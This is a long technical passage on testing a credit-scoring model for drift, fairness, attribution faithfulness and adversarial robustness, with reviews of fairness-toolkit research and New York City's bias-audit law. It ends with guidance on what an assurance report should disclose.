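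That limit is quite high. For a feature with a bell-shaped distribution, KS reaches 0.20 only when the average moves by half a standard deviation, or $20,000 if incomes have a standard deviation of $40,000. The limit can also miss a complete change in a small group. If people over 60 make up 10% of applicants, a change in their records alone cannot push the overall statistic above 0.10. The bank should compute drift separately for each group that is large enough. It should also tune the alarm on its own data, because the settings tested in *KAISEN* did not transfer from one population to another.

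Automatic retraining is also a doubtful response to drift. The newest applicants have no labels yet, so the bank would be retraining on much the same repayment records as before. If the drift comes from a fault, such as a form that starts recording monthly income as annual income, the bank has to fix the form. A drift alarm should start an investigation, which may lead to retraining.

### Drift in attributions

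Many changes in the data don't affect the model. If applicants switch phone brands but the model ignores phones, an alarm on that feature wastes staff time. Mougan Navarro proposes monitoring "explanation shift", a change in the distribution of feature attributions between the training data and new data. The method trains a second classifier to distinguish the two sets of attributions. If the classifier does no better than chance, the method has detected no change in how the model uses its inputs.

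In the linear loan model, $1,000 of debt lowers the score by 0.01 and $1,000 of income raises it by 0.003. Suppose new applicants owe $3,000 more on average and earn $10,000 more. The two effects cancel, so a monitor that tracks only the average score detects no change. The average attributions shift by −0.03 for debt and +0.03 for income, which the second classifier can detect. In experiments with artificial and real data, Mougan Navarro found this method more sensitive to changes in a model's behaviour than methods based on the data or predictions alone.

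The method would miss a recession that halved applicants' chance of repaying if the same kinds of people kept applying, because the inputs, scores and attributions would all stay the same. The change would show up only in repayments, so the bank should watch early signs such as missed payments in the first three months. It should also keep the background data and attribution settings fixed, or it may mistake a change in the explanation method for a change in the applicants.

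Mougan Navarro also compares attributions between social groups. A model might approve men and women at the same rate while penalising men mainly for debts and women mainly for career breaks. A demographic parity check would not reveal this difference, but a classifier that can tell the two groups' attributions apart would reveal it. The difference may only mean that the men owe more, so it justifies further investigation but does not establish unfair treatment.

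### When to test again

Different changes affect different checks:

| Event | What to run again |
|---|---|
| Retraining | All three kinds of check, on validation records not used to choose the model |
| New decision threshold | Fairness metrics and the overstated-income test. Attributions of the score stay the same |
| New input code, serving software, chip or precision | The replay of validation records, then all checks if any decision changes |
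| Toolkit upgrade or reported bug | Every stored result that relied on the affected function |
| Drift in one group's applications | Selection rates by group, and attributions with newer background data |
| A new year of repayments | Positive predictive value and calibration for each group |

Slow changes may not set off any alarm, so the bank also needs a fixed date for the next full test. The interval should depend on how quickly repayments arrive. If most defaults happen within 18 months, a monthly fairness report based on repayments would mostly count the same loans again.

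## Reading the three results together

Suppose a model approves everyone who lives in postcode 1 and refuses everyone else. Groups A and B are the same size, and 80% of group A but only 20% of group B live in postcode 1. The selection rates are 80% and 20%, so the demographic parity difference is 0.6.

An auditor who looks for this disparity with feature attributions can miss it. The model never uses the group, so under the marginal value function the group's attribution is zero for every applicant. Postcode gets +0.5 for people in postcode 1 and −0.5 for everyone else. Leaving the group out of the inputs wouldn't help, because other features can stand in for a sensitive attribute (Ferrara, 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*). The gap would still be 0.6, and the group would have no attribution to inspect.

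It would also be a mistake to infer from a large attribution for sex that a model approves women and men at different rates. The model might add points to women's scores to offset a penalty for career breaks, leaving the approval rates equal.

*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (Cresswell, 2025) reviews two further problems. Explanations of neural networks are often less faithful to the model for some groups than for others, and some explanations do not reveal that a model relies on a sensitive attribute.

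### Tracing a gap to its features

Attributions are more useful once the bank has measured a gap and wants to know where it comes from. SHAP values add up to the model's output minus the background average, which cancels when the bank compares two groups using the same background data:

gap in average output = sum over features of (mean attribution in group A − mean attribution in group B).

In the postcode example, postcode's mean attribution is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5 = +0.3 in group A and −0.3 in group B. The difference is 0.6, so postcode accounts for the whole gap.

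To trace its 10-point gap in true positive rate, the bank would explain the decision (1 for approve, 0 for refuse) instead of the score, and average the explanations only over people who repaid. It might find that time in the job accounts for 6 points, debts for 3 and income for 1. The bank would then know to look at time in the job first, but not whether that feature is fair to use. If the 6 points come from miscounted parental leave, the bank has to correct the data, but if a short time in the job does predict default, it has the harder task of deciding whether to use the feature despite the gap.

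### Robust training and gaps between classes

Adversarial training makes a model more robust by training it on inputs that an attack has altered. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) found in *To be Robust or to be Fair* that it helps some classes much more than others. On CIFAR-10, it raised the error rate on unaltered pictures from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats and from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars. Under attack, the ordinary network got every cat and car wrong, while the adversarially trained one got 82.7% of the cats and 34.3% of the cars wrong.

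*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reported similar differences across datasets and network designs. Giving certain classes more weight in training reduced the differences but lowered overall accuracy or robustness.

Recent models show the same pattern. Hesse and colleagues compared 11 ordinary ImageNet models with adversarially trained counterparts. Robust accuracy, as a share of ordinary accuracy, rose from 0.12 to 0.52, while ordinary accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.74 and a score for how evenly the models performed across classes fell from 0.80 to 0.78. Across all 326 models in the study, however, most good properties improved together, so the less even performance may come from this training method rather than from robustness itself.

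*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) calculated a certified robustness score for each class in 22 models from RobustBench. Cats were the weakest class in 76% of the CIFAR-10 models, and the more robust models tended to have a larger gap between their best and worst classes. Scale could explain part of that trend. If a model's class scores double from 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.2 and 0.6, the gap doubles too, although the worst class is now better protected.

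### Robust training and gaps between people

These results are about classes of pictures rather than groups of people, so they are only indirect evidence about lending. Rivas and Frank (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*. They predicted from 45,222 census records whether people earned more than $50,000, without using sex as an input. They trained each model in three ways: normally, adversarially, and adversarially with a limit on the difference between men's and women's average scores. The attack could change six numerical features by up to 0.3 standard deviations.

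The table gives their averages over three random seeds for logistic regression. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on positive and negative cases, so guessing scores 50%. The gaps are men's rates minus women's, in percentage points.

| | Normal | Adversarial | Adversarial with limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 76.5% | 74.0% | 69.1% |
| Balanced accuracy under attack | 64.1% | 71.9% | 67.3% |
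| Selection rate gap | 19.0 | 18.5 | 9.1 |
| Selection rate gap under attack | 23.9 | 19.2 | 9.2 |
| True positive rate gap | 12.2 | 17.3 | −3.0 |

Adversarial training almost stopped the selection gap from growing under attack, but it hardly changed the original gap. The protection under attack agrees with *To be Robust and to be Fair* (2023), which argues on theoretical grounds that training against attacks on accuracy also protects fairness from attack. A bank that checked only whether the gap was stable could mistake a model with an 18-point gap for a fair one.

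The limit on average scores halved the selection gap, mainly by lowering men's selection rate, which fell by 8.4 points while women's rose by about 1 point. The true positive rate gap changed sign, to −3.0 points, although that is within the variation between seeds. The reversal was clearer in a small neural network, where the gap went from 8.7 to −8.7 points. With the tightest limit, logistic regression under attack had a selection gap of 0.25 points, but women's true positive rate was 19.9 points higher than men's.

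The bank's own figures help explain the reversal. Rivas and Frank split a selection gap into a part from true positive rates, a part from false positive rates and a part from base rates. For the loan model, this gives

0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.10 + (0.70 − 0.60) × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.07 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 0.16.

The base-rate part remains even when error rates are equal, so the bank can bring the total to zero only by giving women a higher true positive rate than men, a higher false positive rate, or both.

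The experiment used only one dataset, and its attack could alter age and a census sampling weight, neither of which an applicant controls. Rivas and Frank disclose that the attack used in training could reach only a third of its nominal budget of 0.3. They didn't test the parity limit without adversarial training, so the results don't show how much combining the two matters.

### Fairness fixes and robustness

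Reducing a fairness gap can also make a model easier to attack. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, explain this with two equally common classes, one more spread out than the other. Suppose the first has scores centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the second has scores centred on 4 with a standard deviation of 2. The model assigns every score above a threshold to the second class, and an attacker can move any score by 0.5:

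| Threshold | Errors, first class | Errors, second class | Average | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.66, fewest errors | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% | 15.1% |
| 1.33, equal errors | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 17.1% |

Equalising the errors moves the threshold towards the tightly packed class, which leaves more cases close enough to the threshold for an attack to change their classification. In experiments on faces and other images, Tran and colleagues found up to 9% more correct predictions that an attack could overturn. The damage was smaller with a training loss that limits the influence of badly misclassified cases.

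The size and direction of the effect depend on where people's scores lie. If the bank lowers the approval threshold into a range where many people score, more of the people it still refuses may be able to get a loan by overstating their income by 5%. If few people score near the new threshold, the robustness result could improve.

### Fairness fixes and attributions

Anderson and Visweswaran (2025), in *The Effect of Enforcing Fairness on Reshaping Explanations in Machine Learning Models*, compared SHAP rankings before and after mitigation. They used Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient method, which retrains a model under a fairness constraint, here equalized odds between Black and non-Black people. They tried it on four types of model and three datasets. The table shows the rank correlation between the two rankings for the simplest and the least stable type:

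| Prediction task | Features | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary infection in young children | 7 | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Reoffending | 9 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Major bleeding in heart patients | 210 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

An explanation written before mitigation may therefore be wrong about the model the bank releases. The study doesn't show how much of the change came from mitigation, because it reports no comparison with an unmitigated model retrained with another seed. Its claims of "significant" differences are also unreliable, because they rest on failing to reject the hypothesis that the two rankings are unrelated. With only seven features, that can easily happen even when the rankings are very similar.

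The neural network for urinary infections shows why the bank has to look at accuracy as well. After mitigation, its recall (true positive rate) fell from 0.529 to 0.0145. Together with the other published figures, this implies that it detected 73 of 138 infections before mitigation and 2 afterwards. Overall accuracy fell only from 75% to 64%, because most of the children had no infection.

*Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (2025) found that a demographic parity constraint spread the attributions over more features and sometimes reversed their signs. The paper illustrates this with randomly chosen individual cases, which don't establish how often it happens.

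Some fairness fixes change decisions without changing the attributions. Suppose the bank keeps its threshold of 0.60 for men and lowers it to 0.55 for women, which may be unlawful. A man and a woman with identical records both score 0.57, and the bank approves only the woman. Their attributions are the same and include only debts, job and income, although sex decided the outcome. The bank would have to explain the whole decision rule, including the thresholds.

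### The order of the work

Since one fix can change the other results, the bank should finish changing the system before it collects the evidence for release:

1. **Correct the data and labels.** A correction here can change every later result.
2. **Set all the limits together.** They should include a minimum true positive rate for each group.
3. **Train and mitigate.** Compare the candidates on accuracy, fairness and robustness using the validation data. Choose the decision threshold last, because retraining changes the scores.
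4. **Freeze the system.** This covers the model, the threshold and the code that prepares the inputs.
5. **Run every check on the frozen system.** Use test records that played no part in the earlier steps, and compute new attributions.

The untouched test set matters because choosing the best of several candidates makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose ten mitigated models each have a true gap of 5 points, and the validation data measure each gap with a standard error of 3 points. If the errors are independent, the smallest measured gap will average about 1.2 points, well within the bank's 3-point tolerance. Testing all ten on the same people makes the errors similar and weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

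If the frozen model fails and the bank changes it in response, the test records become validation data, and the bank needs new records for the next final test. Splitting its current 1,000 records in half would raise the standard error of the true positive rate gap from 3.0 to 4.2 percentage points, so the bank would do better to reserve newly completed loans.

Some problems can be fixed outside the model. If applicants can get loans by overstating their income, the bank could check payslips instead of retraining. This would leave the model's scores and attributions unchanged, though the bank should make sure the new requirement doesn't exclude people with irregular work.

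### What RISED found beyond Fairlearn

A model can pass all three kinds of check and still fail for reasons that none of them covers. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, make this case for their own evaluation framework, which they are promoting as a complement to Fairlearn. They ran both on one XGBoost model that predicts adverse clinical events, using 2,000 artificial patients as the test set. Fairlearn gave a demographic parity difference of 0.086 and an equalized odds difference of 0.113. RISED added these results:

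| RISED test | Result | Limit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions changed by noise or rescaled ages | 6.4% | 5% | Fail |
| Largest gap in AUROC between groups | 0.059 | 0.05 | Inconclusive |
| Most decisions changed by moving the threshold | 19.9% | 10% | Fail |
| Time to score all patients | 1.4 ms | 500 ms | Pass |

AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Someone who saw only this model's overall AUROC of 0.96 would not have detected the two failures.

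The first failure is useful to know about because small differences in how hospitals record data could change some patients' treatment. The threshold failure is less convincing because the test moved the threshold from 0.50 to values as extreme as 0.10 and 0.90, while a move of 0.05 changed only about 2% of decisions. Bellibatlu and colleagues also chose the categories for the comparison. One of these was calibration by group, which Fairlearn users can add themselves.

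### Labels, populations, data and users

All three kinds of check can give good results when the label measures the wrong thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe a widely used US health score that predicted spending on care as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them, and the score steered them away from programmes that would have helped. Within each group, the score was still calibrated to spending. A check that uses spending as the true label can't detect this error. Detecting it requires comparing the label with a separate measure of need.

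Performance can also fall when a model is used on a different population. The Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial hospital tool, passed its developer's internal tests, but when outside researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, its AUROC was 0.63 and it missed 67% of sepsis cases. Epic later revised the model. A bank that expands into a new region faces the same risk, and a robustness test that makes small changes to past applicants' records won't reveal it.

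Data quality affects both the model and the evidence about it. For one heart-disease model, Bellibatlu and colleagues started with 457,670 survey respondents and kept the 44,888 who had no missing answers. Metrics from that tenth of respondents may not apply to the rest. The 2024 survey had dropped its questions on high blood pressure and cholesterol, so a model that relied on those answers would have to be changed before it could run on the new data.

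Finally, a toolkit evaluates the model's output, but staff use that output to make the actual decisions. Suppose the bank achieves a true positive rate of 90% for both sexes. If loan officers then overturn half of the mistaken refusals of men but none of those of women, the rates become 95% for men and 90% for women, and the gap is outside the bank's tolerance again. The bank can detect this by computing the same metrics on the officers' final decisions. To find out whether the model improves those decisions, the bank would need a trial comparing officers' decisions with and without it.

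## Writing and judging the assurance report

After running the checks, the bank has to present the results so that people who took no part in the tests, such as its risk committee or a regulator, can assess them. Safety engineers use a format called an assurance case. It contains a claim, the evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim, along with the argument's assumptions and any known objections.

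### An assurance case for the loan model

Suppose 150 of the bank's 344 refusal letters give debts as the main reason. The bank reruns the model on each of these records with debts lowered to the average, and the score rises in 141 cases. Together with the earlier results, this gives the following case:

| | Fairness | Attribution | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | Among applicants who would repay, approval rates for women and men differ by at most 3 points | Where a letter gives debts as the main reason, lowering them to the average raises the score | Overstating income by up to 5% turns at most 2% of refusals into approvals |
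| **Argument** | The true positive rate is the approval rate among people who repaid | Rerunning the model tests the claim directly | Queries between all the trees' split values cover every permitted overstatement |
| **Evidence** | 378 of 420 men and 192 of 240 women approved, a gap of 10 points (interval 4 to 16) | Score rises in 141 of 150 cases | 5 of 344 refusals change, or 1.5% (interval up to 3.4%) |
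| **Assumptions** | Applicants resemble past borrowers | Job and income stay the same when debts fall | Applicants falsify only their income |
| **Known objections** | The bank has no outcomes for people it refused | Retrained models sometimes give another main reason | A forged payslip could add 40% |
| **Result** | Claim is false | Claim is false as worded | Not yet shown |

None of the three claims holds up, so an honest report on this model would recommend against releasing it. To meet the fairness claim, the bank has to change the model. It can fix the attribution claim by rerunning the model before it sends each letter and dropping the advice about debts when the score doesn't rise. For the robustness claim, it mainly needs more data, roughly 2,500 refusals if the rate stays the same.

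Writing out the argument helps expose evidence that doesn't support the claim. For example, a team might cite the model's pass on predictive parity to support the fairness claim. The written argument would then be that creditworthy women are approved as often as creditworthy men because approved women repay about as often as approved men, which doesn't follow.

An assurance case also goes out of date. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, propose linking each legal duty to a claim, each claim to the measures that control the risk, and each measure to evidence that an auditor can test. If a measure fails, the links show which claim is no longer supported. They designed this for AI agents, which can change too quickly for periodic audits, but the bank could also use it to find which entries to reopen after moving the decision threshold. However, the framework reduces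 each piece of evidence to success or failure, and the bank's robustness result doesn't fit either category.

### How practitioners use the toolkits

Much of the evidence in such a case depends on the choices of whoever ran the toolkit. Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, observed people making these choices. The eleven practitioners who completed the study had all met fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Each first built a model to predict which students needed tutoring, using records of about 650 students at Portuguese secondary schools. Then, in an hour-long interview, they explored Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, chose one and tried to apply it, thinking aloud as they worked.

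Nine of the eleven participants assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute. Seven of them tried to make the model fair by deleting or ignoring such attributes, and none of the seven considered that other features might stand in for them. Seven participants had planned to predict a number, but five of them switched to classification after seeing that the toolkits supported it better. Somebody then has to choose the cut-off between students who need tutoring and students who don't, and that choice can change the gap between groups.

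Most participants copied code from the tutorials, and only one tried to reason about what the choice of metric or sensitive attribute would imply. The participants were beginners with limited time, so the study doesn't show how often such mistakes reach finished products. But time pressure is also common at work. In a survey that accompanied the interviews, 14 of 24 respondents said they would look for the fastest solution to a fairness problem.

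The design of the toolkits may contribute. Wong, Madaio and Merrill (2023), in *Seeing Like a Toolkit*, analysed 27 toolkits for AI ethics, including guides and activities as well as code. They found that the toolkits largely present ethics as technical work for individual developers, but also urge those developers to involve a wider range of people. Few explain how to do this or how to handle differences of power within an organisation. In the bank's case, a developer can compute the 10-point gap but usually has no authority to set the limit at 3. Wong and colleagues studied the toolkits' content, not their users, so their analysis can't show how teams divide the work.

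*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners published up to August 2025. It found that few participants knew the fairness and explanation toolkits well before 2022, but that since 2023 many have used them in their daily work and adapted them to their own needs.

Misuse has also continued. The 2026 review cites a 2023 study in which many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that a model was fair. It also cites a 2020 study in which data scientists trusted explanation plots they didn't fully understand and explained away the model's suspicious behaviour. Several studies from 2023 to 2025 found the same pattern. Most of the review's 161 studies relied on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments, so it can't show how often misuse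 leads to a wrong decision.

*From Expectation to Habit* (Voria, Lambiase and colleagues, 2024) analysed 181 survey responses from software practitioners. The main predictors of whether they intended to use a fairness toolkit were habit and the expectation that it would help them in their work. Habit is useful if it leads a team to test every version, but it can also keep the team running the same metric after the model's purpose has changed. The report should therefore explain why the metric suits the current claim.

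### The case for standard tools

Defenders of the toolkits can reply that a team without one would probably do worse. Practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed in 2026 praised the toolkits for making this work easier to start, since it used to require writing everything from scratch. A quick and easy check is also easier to repeat on every new version, and a second team can install the same library to see whether it gets the same number.

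Outsiders can also inspect the code. By doing so, Fairlearn's developers spotted the problem with AI Fairness 360's average odds difference, and the AttackBench team traced faults in attack software. Similar mistakes in a private script written by the bank could have gone unnoticed for years.

A shared library can also spread a questionable convention, as the World Privacy Forum's review of official guidance showed with the four-fifths rule. The defenders still have the better argument about computation, because most of the misuse described above comes from choices that a library can't make for its user, and switching to private code would make those choices harder to see.

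### What New York's bias audits contain

New York City has tested whether compulsory audits make automated decisions easier for outsiders to judge. Its Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers that use these tools must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

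*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains what an audit has to report. If a tool selects candidates, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest one to get the impact ratio. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample instead of the selection rate.

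The median may have little to do with how an employer uses the scores. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates, and these are 16 men and 4 women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

### How many employers published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and candidate notices from 13. The others may not have broken the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether it covers their tools. An employer that gives a tool's score more weight than any other criterion needs an audit, but one that uses the same tool and gives its score no more weight than an interview may not. Outsiders can't see these weights, so they can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

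Employers may also withhold bad results. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year and points out that a discrimination case can cost much more. Published audits may therefore make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected 44 reports containing 116 audits published up to early November 2024. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. In an earlier count of 386 ratios from 13 reports, 96% were above 0.8. The two figures are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If each ratio independently has a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, an audit with 20 ratios has a 56% chance of including at least one that does.

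### Missing people and invented data

In 83% of the audits, the tool had evaluated some applicants whose race or sex was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much these people could change each result. If a group has n known applicants, s of whom the tool selected, and u further applicants have no recorded group, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from

s / (n + u) to (s + u) / (n + u).

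The lower bound assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to the group and that the tool rejected them, while the upper bound assumes that it selected them. With these bounds, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

An organisation can narrow the bounds by reporting the model's decisions on applicants whose group is unknown. Suppose the bank had another 20 borrowers who repaid but whose sex it didn't know. The formula gives a range of 74% to 82% for the women's true positive rate. If the bank adds that the model approved 15 of the 20, the range shrinks to 78–81%.

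Some audits contained little evidence about the tool. The law allows auditors to use test data when there are too few real records, and one audit used scores from a random number generator. Auditors can also pool records from several employers, so an employer may publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor follows the definition and divides by the highest rate.

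One auditor stated that tools had "passed", including in audits where demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit by this auditor in which a tool had failed in any respect.

### What the official review of enforcement found

The New York State Comptroller examined how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. These cases concern the audit and disclosure rules, so they don't show how many of the tools discriminated.

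The department relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) adds that the department received very few complaints and did not check whether the intake system was working. According to DLA Piper, the department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

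Connecticut has since passed a law on similar tools that takes effect in October 2027. It requires notices to applicants and employees but no bias audit. Cunningham and Witt note that courts may still consider anti-bias testing in discrimination cases, so employers have a reason to keep good records of their tests.

### How data access changes an auditor's conclusion

An auditor can also reach the wrong conclusion if the organisation shares poor data. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) measured this with simulated audits of two models. One predicted reoffending among 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia, and the other predicted public health insurance coverage for 221,702 people in New York State. The team first audited each model with good data, then restricted or damaged the data and compared the results.

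| What the auditor receives | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|
| Confusion matrices with random noise added for privacy | Usually correct, unless the sample is small and the noise is heavy |
| Fewer than 1,000 individual records | Can point to the wrong group as disadvantaged |
| Records without an important feature | Can hide a large gap |
| Records with values missing only for the disadvantaged group | Overstates small gaps and understates large ones |
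| Synthetic records generated to resemble the real ones | Understates gaps or hides them |

A missing feature causes this problem only if the auditor has to run the records through the model or a copy of it. If the records come with the model's original decisions, the auditor can compute the gap without the features.

The warning about small samples is based on a test in which the true gap was 7 points. More than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, showed a gap in the opposite direction. Sampling error alone would reverse the gap only about 1% and 5% of the time, so the published figures probably include other variation, such as differences between the models the team trained.

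The result for synthetic data is more worrying. Data from one generator, PrivBayes, made the models look fair whatever the true gap was. Zaccour and colleagues created their largest gaps by changing people's recorded race, and synthetic data might preserve real gaps of that size better. But the synthetic data also understated the smaller gaps the models had before this change.

The good performance of confusion matrices matters because they are easy to share. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only confusion matrices when it investigated a tax authority algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud, and its analysis served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination. If the bank added random noise averaging two people to each count in its own matrices, the gap in true positive rate would typically move by about 1 point, well below its existing standard error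 of 3 points. An auditor would still need individual records to find out why the gap exists.

### What to report and why

| Item | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Library and version | Bug fixes and new default settings can change the numbers |
| Metric definition, with the function's name and settings | Libraries use the same name, such as "average odds difference", for different formulas |
| Groups and counts, including people whose group is unknown | Readers can recompute the rates and see which groups are too small to judge |
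| Confidence intervals | Readers can see how far the true gap may lie from the measured one |
| Every metric computed, with every grouping and exclusion tried | A team could otherwise publish only its best score, and the multiverse analysis showed how widely one model's scores can vary |
| Attribution settings: method, output explained, value function, background data and seeds | A different choice, such as other background data, can reverse an attribution's sign |
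| Threat model and attack settings: permitted changes, budget, loss, steps and starting points | A weak or broken attack makes a model look robust |
| Served configuration: model version, decision threshold, input code and numerical precision | A change to any of these after the test can alter decisions, so the results may describe a different system |
| Who chose each limit, and when | A limit set after the results are known can be chosen to produce a pass |

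When judging a fairness claim, a reviewer should treat missing group counts as the most serious omission. With the four counts for each group, the reviewer can calculate the rates, their intervals and all the decision-based metrics, even if the report omits them. Nothing else on the list can replace the counts. The bank can't claim that the counts are too burdensome to provide, because it needed them to compute its own result, and the experiments with noisy matrices make privacy a weak excuse for all but the smallest groups. Omitting the served configuration is nearly as serious, but the bank can often fix that by replaying the test records through the live system.

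Missing attack settings should count most heavily against a claim about robustness. A model reported to withstand an unnamed attack in 95% of cases may be robust, but an undefended network got the same score in the faulty Torchattacks run.
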